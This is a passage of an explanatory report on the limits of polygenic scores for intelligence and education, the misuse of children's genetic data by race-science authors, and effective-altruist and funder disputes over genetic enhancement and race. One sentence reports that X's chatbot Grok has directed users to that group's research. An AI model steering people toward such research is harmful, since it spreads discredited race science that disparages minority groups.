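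Scores for intelligence seem to reflect direct effects more. Okbay and colleagues estimated the corresponding ratio for cognitive tests at 0.824, so about 68% of the predictive power was direct. *Comparing Within- and Between-Family Polygenic Score Prediction*, which used British twins, reports a less encouraging result, with effects falling within families by 48% for IQ and 49% for school exam grades. The figure from Okbay and colleagues is more convincing because their family sample was larger, but the gap between the estimates is too big to ignore. The gap matters for enhancement because one couple's embryos are siblings, so parents who choose among them can benefit only from direct effects.

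Larger studies of the usual kind would not remove the problem. In *Family-GWAS reveals effects of environment and mating on genetic associations*, Tan, Jayashankar and colleagues (2025) ran the association study within families, using 17 groups of participants. For education, the correlation between direct effects and ordinary population estimates was 0.69 in the pooled data and averaged 0.55 in the separate groups. Besides being too large, the ordinary estimates therefore give some variants the wrong weight relative to others, and a larger study would reproduce those errors more precisely. Family studies avoid these errors, but they are less precise because relatives differ less genetically and fewer of them have given DNA.

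The scores also predict much less accurately in people whose ancestry differs from that of the people studied, nearly all of whom were European. The 2022 score explained 12.0% and 15.8% of the variation in two samples of Americans with European ancestry, but 1.3% and 2.3% among participants with African ancestry in the same surveys. Part of the reason is that most variants in a score are only markers that tend to accompany a nearby causal variant. Those pairings differ between populations, as does the frequency of the variants. Environments differ too, and the loss of accuracy was greater for education than researchers had found for height or body mass.

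### Why the scores cannot settle the argument about race

It might seem that a researcher could now test Jensen's hypothesis by comparing the average scores of two groups. The difference in their average schooling or IQ is the sum of a genetic difference and an environmental one:

difference in averages = (G₁ − G₂) + (E₁ − E₂)

A score that predicts well within one group doesn't show how large either part is. Worse, small errors that hardly matter when comparing two people from the same population can add up over thousands of variants when comparing populations, because the errors are correlated with ancestry.

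If natural selection keeps a trait near the same level in two populations, they may reach that level through different genetic variants. Researchers who worked mainly with one population will have found more of the variants that matter there. *Population differentiation of polygenic score predictions under stabilizing selection* shows that comparing the populations using only those variants systematically exaggerates their difference in the trait, because the undiscovered variants tend to offset it.

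Others test whether, among people of mixed ancestry, those with more European ancestry score higher. Kleman, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Tread lightly interpreting group differences in genetic risk*, conclude that neither approach can reliably separate real genetic differences from statistical artefacts. In America, for example, ancestry is correlated with skin colour, income and how people are treated, so the comparison can pick up the effects of discrimination. None of this proves that the genetic difference between any two groups is exactly zero, but Rosenberg, Edge and colleagues (2018), in *Interpreting polygenic scores, polygenic adaptation, and human phenotypic differences*, argue that it should be small for a trait that selection has not affected.

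### How race-science authors obtained children's DNA

These limits have not stopped people from using the data for race science. In the worst documented case, Bryan Pesta, a management professor at Cleveland State University, asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) in April 2018 for data from a federal database on about 9,500 children in Philadelphia. He said he was studying sex differences in brain size and ability. *Genetic Data From Over 20,000 U.S. Children Misused for ‘Race Science’* (McIntire, 2026), a New York Times investigation, quotes an email in which Pesta's collaborator John Fuerst called this topic "a sneaky way" to get data for studying race. Pesta denies misleading the NIH.

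In August 2019 Pesta, Fuerst, Emil Kirkegaard and Jordan Lasker published a paper in a journal that Pesta edited. They reported that mixed-race children with more European ancestry were more intelligent, and said that genes were probably the reason. Their only measure of social background was the parents' education. The Harvard geneticist Alexander Gusev called the approach "playacting at doing science".

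The following month, the NIH ordered Pesta to stop work and began to investigate him. About a year later, with the investigation still open, it gave him data from the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study, which follows more than 11,000 American children. In 2021 the NIH suspended his access for three years, its most severe penalty up to that time, and Cleveland State fired him in 2022. By then it was too late to recover control of the data, and Pesta could not say for certain whether Fuerst had copied it. The group has used ABCD data in at least 16 papers. In one of them, Fuerst ranked ten-year-olds by ethnic group, with as few as 17 children in a group. Lasker cited the study for a chart about race and brain size in a post that received 670,000 views on X. X's chatbot, Grok, has directed users to the group's research.

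The Pioneer Fund also gave tens of thousands of dollars to a foundation that Pesta and Fuerst had set up. A study like ABCD costs far more, but the group did not have to pay to collect any DNA. A donor to a respectable genetic database can therefore end up subsidising race science without giving its authors any money.

The families learned about it from the newspaper. In their *Letter to ABCD Participants and Parents*, the ABCD Study's leaders explained that they had wanted to spare families distress and avoid drawing attention to the papers. They stressed that nobody had released names or addresses. These reasons seem sincere, but several families told McIntire that they would never have taken part if they had known that others could use the data this way. If such families stop volunteering, research on addiction and mental health will suffer along with research on intelligence.

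Misuse on this scale looks rare. The NIH has approved more than 92,000 requests for genetic data since 2007, and McIntire found records of 63 lapses, fewer than one per thousand requests. Many were unrelated to race. However, a federal watchdog reported in April 2025 that the NIH lacked the resources to monitor downloads properly and might be missing violations, so the true number is probably higher.

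### Restrictions on data and publishing

Researchers who had not deceived anyone also had trouble getting data. James Lee, a behavioural geneticist at the University of Minnesota and the first author of the 2018 education study, wrote about this in *Don't Even Go There*, published in City Journal in October 2022. He and colleagues elsewhere had applied to use the NIH's main genetic database to study how intelligence, education and health are related. Lee says the NIH sometimes refused access to part of the data, saying such work was "stigmatizing", and in some cases withdrew access it had already granted. He says none of the studies compared races or sexes.

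It is hard to know how often this happened, because Lee did not identify the applications and the NIH did not answer a College Fix reporter who asked about his claims while writing *NIH denies scientists access to genetic databases if research deemed stigmatizing*. But the NIH did discourage research that it thought might promote negative stereotypes, so his account is plausible.

Lee's experience and Pesta's suggest that the NIH was wrong to screen applications by their stated purpose, which turns away some people who honestly write "intelligence" on the form and lets in people who lie. Kirkegaard advised Pesta to "mask the nature of the study with usual medical terms". Checking who the applicants are may work better. British authorities blocked Kirkegaard and his European colleagues from the country's genetic database because they were not bona fide researchers. But this check would not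 have stopped Pesta, who had a real university post.

The NIH has since tightened some rules and loosened others. It now requires users of ABCD data to take training and pass a test, and it keeps the data on a more secure platform. But within weeks of Donald Trump's return to office in 2025, it removed skin colour, ancestry and ethnicity from its description of stigmatising research in the guidelines for one large genetic database. After McIntire's article appeared in January 2026, the Society for Research in Child Development (SRCD) and more than 160 scientists wrote to the NIH, asking it to strengthen protections and inform the families. *It's Time to Safeguard Genomic Data* (2026), from the Petrie-Flom Center, a health-law centre at Harvard, also calls for tighter safeguards. The National Association of Scholars, which campaigns against what it sees as political bias in universities, instead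 described the reaction as an activist outcry to censor data.

Journals have also become more cautious. In August 2022 *Nature Human Behaviour* published guidance that asks authors to consider whether their work could harm the groups they study, and allows editors to request changes or, in severe cases, refuse publication. Lee describes this as a refusal to publish studies that find "the wrong kind of differences between human groups". This is a hostile paraphrase, because the guidance doesn't ban any particular finding. But it gives editors a lot of discretion, and a young researcher could reasonably decide that studying intelligence is not worth the trouble.

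Stephen Hsu, a theoretical physicist who co-founded the embryo-testing company Genomic Prediction, is the clearest case of an individual losing a position over the subject. In June 2020 the graduate students' union at Michigan State University campaigned to remove him as senior vice-president for research. The union objected to his statements about genetics, intelligence and race, and to his promotion of a study of police shootings. Hsu rejected the charge of racism and many academics signed a petition in his defence, but the university's president asked him to resign. He did so within days, though he kept his professorship. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* describes him addressing a Berkeley conference on human genetic engineering five years later.

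Hsu's resignation can't be attributed entirely to his interest in intelligence, because his opponents had several complaints and he resigned in the weeks after the murder of George Floyd. Still, the case shows that stigma tends to hurt university leaders more than company founders, since university leaders depend on the goodwill of staff and students and are easy to replace, while founders need only investors and customers. Stigma may therefore push work on intelligence out of publicly accountable institutions and into businesses without that accountability.

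Pesta also presented himself as a victim of cancel culture, with much less reason. A federal judge found that Cleveland State had fired him for misconduct with restricted data, not for his opinions. An appeals court agreed in November 2025.

### Whether the research is worth doing

The psychologist Kathryn Paige Harden makes the best-known egalitarian case for the research in *The Genetic Lottery* (2021). She argues that nobody earns their genes, so people who do well partly because of them deserve their advantages no more than people who inherit money. She also thinks that ignoring genes leads to bad social science. If children whose parents read to them do better at school, the reading may have helped, but those parents also passed on their genes. A government that overlooks this could spend heavily on the wrong programme. She also warns that if egalitarians abandon the subject, only people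 with much worse politics will be left to interpret it.

Visscher (2022), a geneticist who worked on the education studies, recommends Harden's book in *Genetics of cognitive performance, education and learning* and calls the evidence that genes contribute to individual differences in ability "overwhelming". He is right on that narrow point, which even the sibling comparisons support. Harden's moral argument is also attractive, but it hardly depends on the research, because people can believe that luck should not decide who lives well without knowing which genetic variants are associated with a university degree.

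Her scientific argument does depend on it, and here the critics have a point. In a trial that randomly assigns children to a reading programme, adjusting for a score that explains 13% of the variation in the outcome would let researchers get the same precision with about 13% fewer children. This is useful, but the children's earlier test results would usually help more and cost less to collect. The score is more useful where researchers cannot run a trial and need to know how much of a family's influence is genetic.

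Critics weigh these benefits against the risk that the research will change what people believe. Merchant fears that talk of genes for intelligence will persuade people that social and racial inequality is natural, and encourage parents to spend on their own children's DNA instead of supporting public investment. This could happen even if embryo selection barely works. The effect is difficult to measure, though, and the belief that such inequality is natural was widespread long before anyone could calculate a polygenic score.

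The gravest example of misuse is the murder of ten Black people at a supermarket in Buffalo in 2022. The killer cited a paper on the genetics of educational attainment in his manifesto, according to The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute in New York State. He had plenty of other racist material, so it would be too simple to say that the paper caused the attack. Erik Parens, a scholar at the center, understands why such a case makes people want to ban the research, but he argues against a ban.

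Lee and others who call the restrictions censorship argue that the public paid for the databases and that officials should protect participants' privacy without judging what researchers might find. Adam Candeub, now the top lawyer at the Federal Communications Commission, compared the NIH's policy to the persecution of Galileo in a 2024 law review article. Lee also makes a stronger, more practical argument that education and intelligence are risk factors for many diseases, so blocking research on them holds back medicine too. The findings of Okbay and colleagues partly support this. Their education score helped to predict all ten diseases they examined, adding on average about half as much predictive power as scores designed for the diseases themselves. But participants have an interest in how others use their DNA even when nobody can identify them, and it is wrong to call every attempt to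 respect that interest censorship.

### What ethics review and public explanations achieved

Parens and the bioethicist Michelle Meyer led a working group for The Hastings Center that tried to agree on rules for this research. Its members included Harden, geneticists from the education studies and several critics of the field. The group's report, *Wrestling with Social and Behavioral Genomics* (2023), recommends extra care with any study of a sensitive trait. It also calls for a compelling justification before anyone conducts, funds or publishes a study that compares racial, ethnic or ancestry groups on such a trait. All the members agreed that researchers must at least make a convincing case that their design could produce valid results. Some would also require that the likely social benefits outweigh the risks.

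The disagreement matters less if Kleman and colleagues are right that present methods cannot reliably detect genetic differences between groups. Nearly every study of racial gaps in intelligence would then fail the condition that everyone accepted, and members would have to settle the question of social risk only if the methods improved.

The report has no legal force, however, and ordinary ethics review does not make up for this. Under American rules, review boards should not count the possible long-term effects of research on public policy as a risk. Studies of existing data without names often need no full review. The working group also consulted a board of community members, but Martschenko, Callier and colleagues (2023), in *Wrestling with Public Input on an Ethical Analysis of Scientific Research*, acknowledge that this board had no obvious role in overseeing research. Its members could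 influence the wording of recommendations but not stop a study.

The field's other main remedy is the public FAQ. The Social Science Genetic Association Consortium (SSGAC), which ran the four education studies, usually publishes one with a major paper to explain what readers can and cannot conclude from it. The Hastings Center now keeps a public collection of these FAQs. They clearly explain the points people most often get wrong, and a journalist or teacher who reads one is unlikely to claim that scientists have found "the gene for" going to university.

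It is hard to tell how many misunderstandings the FAQs have prevented, but they have not prevented deliberate misuse. According to press reports, the Buffalo killer cited the 2018 education study, which came with a long FAQ. Pesta's group knew the objections to its methods and published anyway. The warnings also have not stopped companies from selling embryo tests for intelligence. An FAQ seems best at protecting researchers from charges of carelessness, which has some value for a funder that expects hostile questions.

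The field kept its funding. The consortium's samples grew 24-fold between 2013 and 2022, with much of the later data coming from customers of the genetic-testing company 23andMe, and Lee co-authored both the 2022 study and the 2025 family study. The Robert Wood Johnson and Russell Sage foundations helped pay for the Hastings project, so large charities were willing to publicly support at least work on the ethics of the subject. Research on intelligence itself has grown more slowly, possibly because IQ tests are expensive, so stigma may not explain the whole difference.

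In its published papers, the consortium has also thanked Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the US National Institute on Aging and the European Research Council for support. The adviser to the largest funder of AI-risk work was therefore once prepared to support genetic research on education, despite the field's history. But it was paying for studies of adults who had finished school, which are much easier to defend than an attempt to change the intelligence of future children.

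## Disputes over genetics and race among effective altruists, 2019 to 2026

Some effective altruists wanted to change the intelligence of future children. In 2019 a contributor to the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, proposed genetic enhancement as a cause for the movement, and the readers who replied were mostly curious. When Benson-Tilsen made a similar proposal there in 2026, one reader was tired of writing the same objection every six months. Effective altruists quarreled repeatedly about race between the two posts, and only some of those quarrels concerned enhancement.

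### A friendly reception in 2019

The 2019 post argued that better genes could make people happier and healthier, and that a cleverer and kinder population would cope better with dangerous technology. It also argued that a hundred scientists of von Neumann's ability would not speed up hardware much, because progress there depends mostly on demand, but that they might well work out how intelligence operates, which would make AI easier to align. One reader replied that this depended largely on what the scientists chose to work on.

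Some of the proposals came close to the old eugenics. The post suggested paying people with desirable traits to reproduce, for example through high fees for sperm and egg donors with good genetic profiles. This is much like Muller's "germinal choice". Even so, hardly anyone raised race or the movement's reputation. The main doubts were practical, for example that charitable money might change little because parents would probably demand the technology anyway. One reader suggested testing the opponents' fears by checking whether people who hear that a trait is partly genetic become more contemptuous of those who lack it.

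The post discussed whether the subject was too taboo and concluded that it was not. It cited a Pew poll in which most Americans supported editing embryos to treat disease, but only 20% supported doing so to raise intelligence.

### Bostrom's email and the closure of his institute

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, did as much as any academic to make AI risk a respectable subject, mainly through his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He had also long defended human enhancement. In January 2023 he learned that Émile Torres, a critic of his work, had found an email Bostrom had sent in 1996 to a mailing list about future technology. In it Bostrom, then 23, wrote a sentence saying that Black people were less intelligent than white people, and added that he liked the sentence and thought it was true. He also used a racial slur when describing how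 others would hear it.

Bostrom published the email himself, with an apology. In *Apology for an Old Email* (2023) he called it disgusting and blamed unequal schooling, nutrition and health care for some disparities in ability. He left the question of whether genes also contribute to group differences to people with more expertise. He then said that he did not support eugenics as most people understand the word, but favoured wide parental choice over embryos, including for some enhancements. These positions are consistent with one another. But by setting them all out in one document, he put his case for enhancement next to a racist email, and critics who already thought his philosophy eugenic had little left to do. Vice's *Prominent AI Philosopher and Father of Longtermism Sent Very Racist Email* recalled his past concern about "dysgenic pressures", the idea that a population's heredity can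 deteriorate. (Longtermism is the view that protecting the long-run future is a key moral priority.)

The Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the forum, condemned Bostrom's "recklessly flawed and reprehensible words". One member objected in a comment under the statement that it did not represent the views of almost anyone they knew in the movement. Some readers thought Bostrom's apology was reasonable, but a commenter on *Nick Bostrom's "Apology for an Old Email"* could not tell whether he considered the email wrong in itself or merely bad publicity, and thought an apology made for the sake of reputation was worth little.

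The argument among members may have done as much harm as the email. In *A personal response to Nick Bostrom's "Apology for an Old Email"*, one member wrote that they found debating race and IQ exceptionally hard emotionally and did not plan to do much of it. A commenter on *Do better, please*, who had been involved in the movement for about a year, said the forum's response had shaken their belief in its ability to grow and do good.

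Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute on 16 April 2024, fifteen months after the apology. The evidence mostly points to causes other than the email. In its closing statement, the institute blamed "administrative headwinds" in the Faculty of Philosophy, which had frozen its fundraising and hiring from 2020, more than two years before the email came out. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts. The student newspaper Cherwell implied a connection by headlining its report "Institute accused of 'eugenics on steroids' shut down by Oxford University".

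Tom Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* (2024) describes a long feud over administration. The institute wanted to hire quickly and work with outside groups, while the faculty valued papers in leading philosophy journals. Staff counted 308 emails to get one small grant paid into their account, and the university criticized them for using Gmail and travelling without risk assessments. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who led the institute's scheme for young researchers, resigned in 2021 with a letter saying that Bostrom had put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Bostrom says Oxford told him that it lacked the capacity to manage the institute and that the email had nothing to do with the decision, and Oxford has not contradicted him.

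The email may still have made a rescue harder, though this is speculation based on the timing. The university suspended Bostrom while it investigated and forbade him to contact his colleagues. It also refused to discuss the institute's future with them, because that was a matter for the director. In August 2023 it found that he was not a racist and that his apology was sincere, but by then the institute had spent months without a leader while its staff looked for another home. No one has shown that the scandal caused the closure, though some people cite the closure as proof that a race scandal can destroy an AI-risk organisation.

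### The poverty post and the Manifest speakers

In October 2023 a forum user called Ives Parr made an effective-altruist case for using genetic enhancement to end poverty. Parr argued that national differences in IQ help to explain why some countries are poor, that genes contribute to those differences, and that faster progress in reproductive technology could therefore address a root cause of poverty. Unlike the 2019 proposal, Parr's relied on the claim that groups differ genetically in IQ, although present methods cannot reliably detect such differences.

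Some replies attacked the national IQ data as shoddy or even fraudulent. Others accepted the premise for the sake of argument but still saw little for a charity to do. One reader said the movement had a limited supply of "controversy points" and should spend them on something with a better return. Another thought it would be awful to test a technology in poor countries when rich countries found it deeply controversial. Parr answered that couples would use the technology voluntarily, and that stopping them would be the real coercion.

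The dispute became much angrier in April 2024, when a pseudonymous critic posted *An instance of white supremacist and Nazi ideology creeping* onto the forum. The critic showed that Parr had repeatedly cited Richard Lynn and Emil Kirkegaard, and had defended using the journal *Mankind Quarterly*. The journal's founding advisory board included Otmar von Verschuer, the former director of the Berlin eugenics institute.

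Parr replied that offensive quotations from cited authors had no bearing on the argument. This reply relies on decoupling, or judging a claim apart from who makes it and what people associate it with. Decoupling often makes sense, but it works badly here because Lynn had compiled much of the national IQ data himself, so readers had good reason to ask whether they could trust him. Parr had a better complaint about the critic's use of an essay on restricting births, saying that the passage was part of an argument against immigration controls and that the essay went on to oppose restrictions on both births and immigration.

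A forum member called titotal raised six objections to hosting such discussions. titotal argued that the discussions make minorities uncomfortable, which could drive out people who object to racism until mostly racists remain. They also cause bitterness, lead uninformed readers to racist sources and give the movement's enemies material to use against it. titotal added that the evidence is usually poor and that eugenics is very unlikely to become an effective cause. Only the objection about the movement's enemies is mainly about reputation. Better public relations would not address the other five, so a donor who agreed with titotal would have reason to stay away even without press coverage.

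Two months later, in June 2024, the argument turned from posts to conference speakers when The Guardian criticised Lighthaven, a venue in Berkeley, for hosting speakers it linked to eugenics and race science. Lighthaven is owned by Lightcone, the organisation that runs LessWrong, and hosts Manifest, an annual festival about prediction markets, in which people bet on future events. Austin Chen, an organiser who had invited about two-thirds of Manifest's special guests, responded with *Why so many "racists" at Manifest?* (2024). His list of 57 featured speakers included Jonathan Anomaly, Stephen Hsu and Richard Hanania, a political writer who had once opposed interracial marriage under a pseudonym. It also included Yudkowsky, Soares, and two people who then worked for Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith. Speakers do not usually choose who else appears, but anyone who wanted to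 connect AI safety with race science could point to the programme.

Chen said that having something to add mattered more than having an unblemished past, and that prediction markets need people who disagree. He did not endorse everything his guests had said, and found some of Hanania's posts distasteful. Months before the event, he and his colleagues had worried that too many provocative guests would put reasonable people off. They tried to balance the provocative guests by inviting others known for being warm and kind.

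An attendee who mostly enjoyed the festival thought the balance was wrong. In *My experience at the controversial Manifest 2024* (2024), this person counted eight special guests, across Manifest and a related event, with ties to eugenics or "human biodiversity", a newer name for race science. These guests attracted others who would raise race with strangers to see how receptive they were. A member of the venue's team replied that The Guardian's article was inaccurate in almost every paragraph, and Quillette's *In Defence of Manifest 2024* (2024) called the reporting "truly lamentable journalism". The attendee agreed that the article was flawed but thought its main point stood. That judgement is more worrying for the rationalists than the article because it came from somebody who liked them and would probably go again.

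The publicity does not seem to have much changed who was invited. The philosopher David Thorstad, a persistent critic of effective altruism, notes that protests in 2023 reduced Hanania's talk to a book signing, but the organisers brought him back as a special guest the next year. Hsu and Cremieux both spoke again in 2025 and 2026. Press reports have identified Cremieux as Jordan Lasker, one of Pesta's co-authors.

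### The 2026 thread

Benson-Tilsen posted *New cause area* (2026) on 1 March under the name TsviBT. He wrote that the forum had hardly discussed human intelligence amplification. A reader replied with links to six earlier posts, including the 2019 proposal, Parr's essay and the attack on Parr's sources. Benson-Tilsen had missed them because he had searched for his own term. He avoids "enhancement" because he thinks it sounds as if somebody has already decided what counts as a better person.

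The same reader made the main case against him, arguing that reopening the subject undermines the work many effective altruists do in the global south and "severely risks our reputation and credibility" in global health. The reader said it also makes the movement less welcoming to racial groups that have suffered oppression and genocide in the name of such ideas, and believed that people who would have made fantastic effective altruists had already turned away. Avoiding the subject of group differences would not help, in the reader's view, because the harm comes from the history, and nobody in the movement has enough tact to prevent it. The reader wanted the movement's leaders to condemn race science loudly, and eugenics more broadly.

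The concern about global health deserves more weight than it usually gets in arguments about AI. A charity that distributes bed nets depends on governments and staff in African and Asian countries. It could lose their trust if another part of the movement funds enhancement, and it has nothing to gain from the grant. The risk is plausible, but the objector did not name a partner who had withdrawn.

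Others objected on moral grounds. One reader accepted that Benson-Tilsen wanted to avoid coercion and racism, but said Benson-Tilsen would have little say over the technology once it existed. The reader expected that if Bulgarians adopted it and Romanians banned it, Bulgarians would treat Romanians as inferiors. Benson-Tilsen replied that the children would vary too much to form a distinct class, especially if the technology were cheap and open to everyone, though he admitted he had not investigated this worry. Another reader raised a practical doubt, that advanced AI might arrive before the children grew up.

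He answered the reputational worry by saying that the subject is "probably not nearly as taboo as you think". He put public support at roughly 45% for preventing disease and 30% for increasing intelligence, and pointed out that mainstream journals and government committees discuss these technologies openly. The second point is stronger. If his rough figures are right, most people still oppose selecting for intelligence, and a poll is weak evidence of how strongly a health ministry or a prospective employee would react. Mainstream discussion does show that an organisation can examine the technology without disgrace, but funding its development is a larger step.

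He also set out a position that he considers pluralist and opposed to eugenics. He rejects paying particular kinds of people to have children or not to have them, one form of which the 2019 post had recommended. He wants disability groups and other critics to help decide how society uses the technology, and says he is interested only in differences between individuals with and without a particular gene variant. He admits that he works on enhancement because of AI, but wants a "motivational firewall" between that motive and what he asks society to do. Parents would choose for their own reasons, and nobody could pressure them by appealing to humanity's survival.

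This is a serious attempt to reconcile the AI argument with the liberal defence's focus on the family. It would restrain an organisation that kept to it, but it would help less against bad publicity, since a journalist could accurately report that an AI-risk donor was paying for cleverer children to survive AI. Benson-Tilsen partly concedes this, saying that a newcomer could not easily tell whether the movement's work on the subject was eugenic, even if it was not, and that he has not thought much about how to explain the difference.

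His last demand was that effective altruism tell the public if it had decided not to pursue the cause, or even to debate it. He accepted that a group may make such a decision. But the movement has no body that could make one, and its silence may reflect many separate choices. The argument applies better to a large funder, which makes decisions and can explain them. Benson-Tilsen has said that he asked a couple of people at Coefficient Giving whether it was worth applying to work there as a grantmaker in this field, and heard nothing back. He later reduced his request to the movement, asking only that some effective altruists investigate whether the area deserves substantially more money.

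### Whether the movement lost people

*EA should unequivocally condemn race science*, which a former employee of effective-altruist organisations posted a few months after Manifest 2024, gives the fullest version of the argument about lost recruits. It argues that most people find race science repellent and have no time to study every movement they come across, so they look elsewhere when a group seems to tolerate it. The writer would have looked elsewhere too, and had become embarrassed to admit at parties to being an effective altruist. The writer concedes that nobody can count the people lost this way, because "we'll obviously never hear from them".

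In the discussion of Chen's defence, a professional forecaster who runs an AI think tank said they would normally be enthusiastic about Manifest but stayed away because of speakers like Hanania. This is the clearest documented case of a lost ally, although the forecaster avoided only the festival and did not leave AI safety. The forecaster also withdrew one example after misreading an essay by Hanania. Another participant replied that they would rather the forecaster stayed away than used their influence to keep Hanania out. The movement can therefore also lose people by excluding speakers. The 2024 post acknowledges this and favours keeping those who detest race science.

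The best survey evidence is Rethink Priorities' *Updates on Community Health Survey Results*, based on 398 effective altruists questioned in December 2023 and January 2024. Of these, 304 explained why they were dissatisfied with the movement. Concerns about diversity, inclusion and justice were very important in 19% of the answers, or about 58 people. They came up at some level of importance in 38%, more than any other kind of complaint. However, the category covers sex, age and nationality as well as race, and a few of the complaints were that the movement worried about these things too much.

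The collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by the movement's donor Sam Bankman-Fried, was by far the most prominent specific scandal and was a very important reason in 13% of the answers. Rethink Priorities does not name Bostrom's email among the scandals, although it had come out less than a year earlier. The survey also found that 31% of respondents had stopped using the name "EA" while still promoting its ideas, but FTX could easily account for that. None of this rules out a serious loss, since people who had left were unlikely to answer and people who never joined could not. The survey also predates the quarrels of 2024.

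Most of this evidence is about racist remarks and race science, and it is unclear how much of it applies to enhancement. The forecaster objected to Hanania's views on Black people and did not mention embryo screening. The 2024 post proposes that the forum ban race science but not enhancement, and it lists pro-natalism among the difficult subjects that members could usefully discuss instead. Forum voters also seem to distinguish between race science and enhancement. Benson-Tilsen's post had a score of +22 at one count, while a commenter in 2024 reported a score of −36 for Parr's, which had been positive at times. Outsiders may be less likely to make this distinction, as the main objector in 2026 feared.

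The 2024 post also urged the movement's funders not to support people or organisations with a history of associating with race science, even if that meant "missing out on a small number of potentially valuable projects" and treating a few people unfairly. By then Good Ventures was already withdrawing from several sensitive causes.

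## Good Ventures' 2024 withdrawal from sensitive causes

In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a few areas and did not expect to enter new ones soon. Funders rarely explain such decisions in detail, but Moskovitz spent hours answering questions about this one on the EA Forum. His comments are the best public record of how a major AI-risk funder weighs non-financial downsides. Human intelligence enhancement hardly came up, although many of his reasons would apply to it.

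### What the announcement changed

Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, investigated and recommended grants, but the money belonged to Moskovitz and Tuna. In the early days staff had emailed Tuna for approval of each grant, and later they had decided much more for themselves. Earlier in 2024 Alexander Berger, the chief executive, wrote that the couple were becoming more involved again, and that their views would now affect some decisions that staff had recently been making alone.

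According to Good Ventures, the areas it was leaving accounted for less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. It had expanded quickly and taken on more causes than its leaders had time to engage with, so they wanted to concentrate on work where they felt "more bought in". Good Ventures took responsibility for the decision and said Open Philanthropy's staff had not made it. It apologised to the affected grantees and acknowledged that it was very likely giving up significant opportunities to do good.

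The 5% figure is a share of existing spending, so it leaves out causes Good Ventures might otherwise have started funding, such as intelligence enhancement. It also doesn't show how heavily some small fields relied on one donor. Rethink Priorities, for example, said that Good Ventures' grants for farmed invertebrates and wild animals had supported much of its work over the previous 18 months.

The rule against new causes mattered more for enhancement than the cuts did. Good Ventures said that the rule applied "by default", which allowed for exceptions, but Berger wrote that Open Philanthropy would set a higher bar for any grant that might use up the donors' limited attention. A programme officer proposing enhancement would have had to argue for a cause that was both new and controversial. Money was not the obstacle, since Good Ventures planned to keep increasing its giving, and Coefficient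 Giving (2024), in its review of the previous year, described expanding its work on global catastrophic risks, the programme that includes AI.

### Which causes lost funding

Good Ventures did not publish a list of the causes it was leaving, so readers had to piece one together. Berger gave only one example, research on whether AI systems might have minds that deserve moral concern (known in the field as work on digital minds). This was a new area that his staff had hoped to explore, and he invited other donors to take it up.

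A forum commenter offered a longer list: wild animal welfare, the welfare of all invertebrates (including farmed shrimp), digital minds, and gene editing. The inclusion of gene editing is very weak evidence about enhancement. The commenter gave no source and said they did not know about "gene editing for humans, like for malaria". They probably meant the editing of animals, since they thought their list was nearly complete for animal causes and knew less about the others. Rethink Priorities' experience confirms the entries on wild animals and invertebrates, but nobody at Good Ventures or Open Philanthropy seems to have confirmed the one on gene editing.

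Good Ventures had also been avoiding some right-of-centre work on AI policy and some research on the long-run future, which became clear when it reopened both areas in 2025. Organisations close to the rationalists also lost support, even when they worked on AI safety.

### Moskovitz's reasons

Moskovitz's main point was that every grant uses up more than money. He mentioned energy, attention, stress and political influence, which he said are more limited than capital. He wrote that while the movement was growing fast, capital had felt almost infinite and people had assumed everything else was too.

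Moskovitz was willing to put up with more for work he strongly believed in. He was anxious about retribution for his national political work, but he had enough conviction to tolerate that. The sums for insect welfare were small, but after thinking about it for a long time, he still wasn't convinced that it was a better use of money than helping chickens, cows or pigs. He wanted somebody who felt strongly about it to take over. Enhancement would probably fare badly by this standard, because even a sympathetic donor might doubt that the children would grow up in time to help with AI.

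Moskovitz also worried about the movement's reputation. He argued that work on digital minds encourages people to think that AI safety is about machines becoming conscious and turning on us, as in the *Terminator* films, when AI could cause a catastrophe in many other ways. Habryka, who runs Lightcone, doubted that this research would cause any serious embarrassment. Another commenter disagreed, because even highly educated friends outside the movement found it strange to spend money on the welfare of future machines. Moskovitz said he did not think the research was wrong in itself, and hoped that another donor would pay for it and explain it to the public.

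One reader pointed out that most of the recent bad press had been about the collapse of FTX and causes that Good Ventures would continue to fund, especially AI risk, while very little had been about the causes it was dropping. Moskovitz accepted that the bad press would continue, but said that he belonged to the "less is less" school of public relations. The reader had a point, since Good Ventures was cutting causes over embarrassment that had mostly not happened yet. However, if a donor waits for the embarrassment before withdrawing, it will already have made the grants that caused it.

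Moskovitz felt responsible for what grantees did, and had found that the public held him responsible too. Some forum members suggested that he endow an independent organisation to fund unusual projects, so that critics could not blame him for its choices. He had once proposed this himself, but his team told him, rightly in his view, that it was naive. As an example of such blame, he cited a 2019 grant to a group that later supported Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's controversial district attorney. The grant was for unrelated work and Moskovitz had not voted for Boudin, but many people in the city still disliked him for the connection. A public clarification helped only a little.

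Some of Moskovitz's objection was more personal. He no longer wanted to discover that he had paid to give a platform to somebody he loathed. He named nobody, but he was writing in the month of the dispute over Manifest's speakers, and one commenter wondered whether he meant Hanania. That commenter thought it unfair to blame the rationalists for the festival. Moskovitz replied that the rationalists' norms of decoupling actively make room for such people, even in spaces that are not their own. He said he could decide whether to "fuel" the movement's norms, even though he could not choose them.

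He had first tried a more selective approach. It failed because he could not predict well enough, when he made a grant, how much trouble the project would later cause, and he did not trust Open Philanthropy's judgement enough either. He therefore withdrew in "broad strokes", and said that he would rather give up some value than remain responsible for the rationalist community. This is discouraging for someone like Benson-Tilsen, whose safeguards against coercion and racism might satisfy a donor who judges each project separately, but would do less to reassure one who doubts that anyone can tell in advance which projects will go wrong.

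### Habryka's account

Habryka was the most persistent critic of the decision. He is not neutral, since Lightcone could no longer get grants from Good Ventures and he believes Open Philanthropy does more harm than good. But he had dealt with its staff for years, and parts of his account match what Moskovitz wrote.

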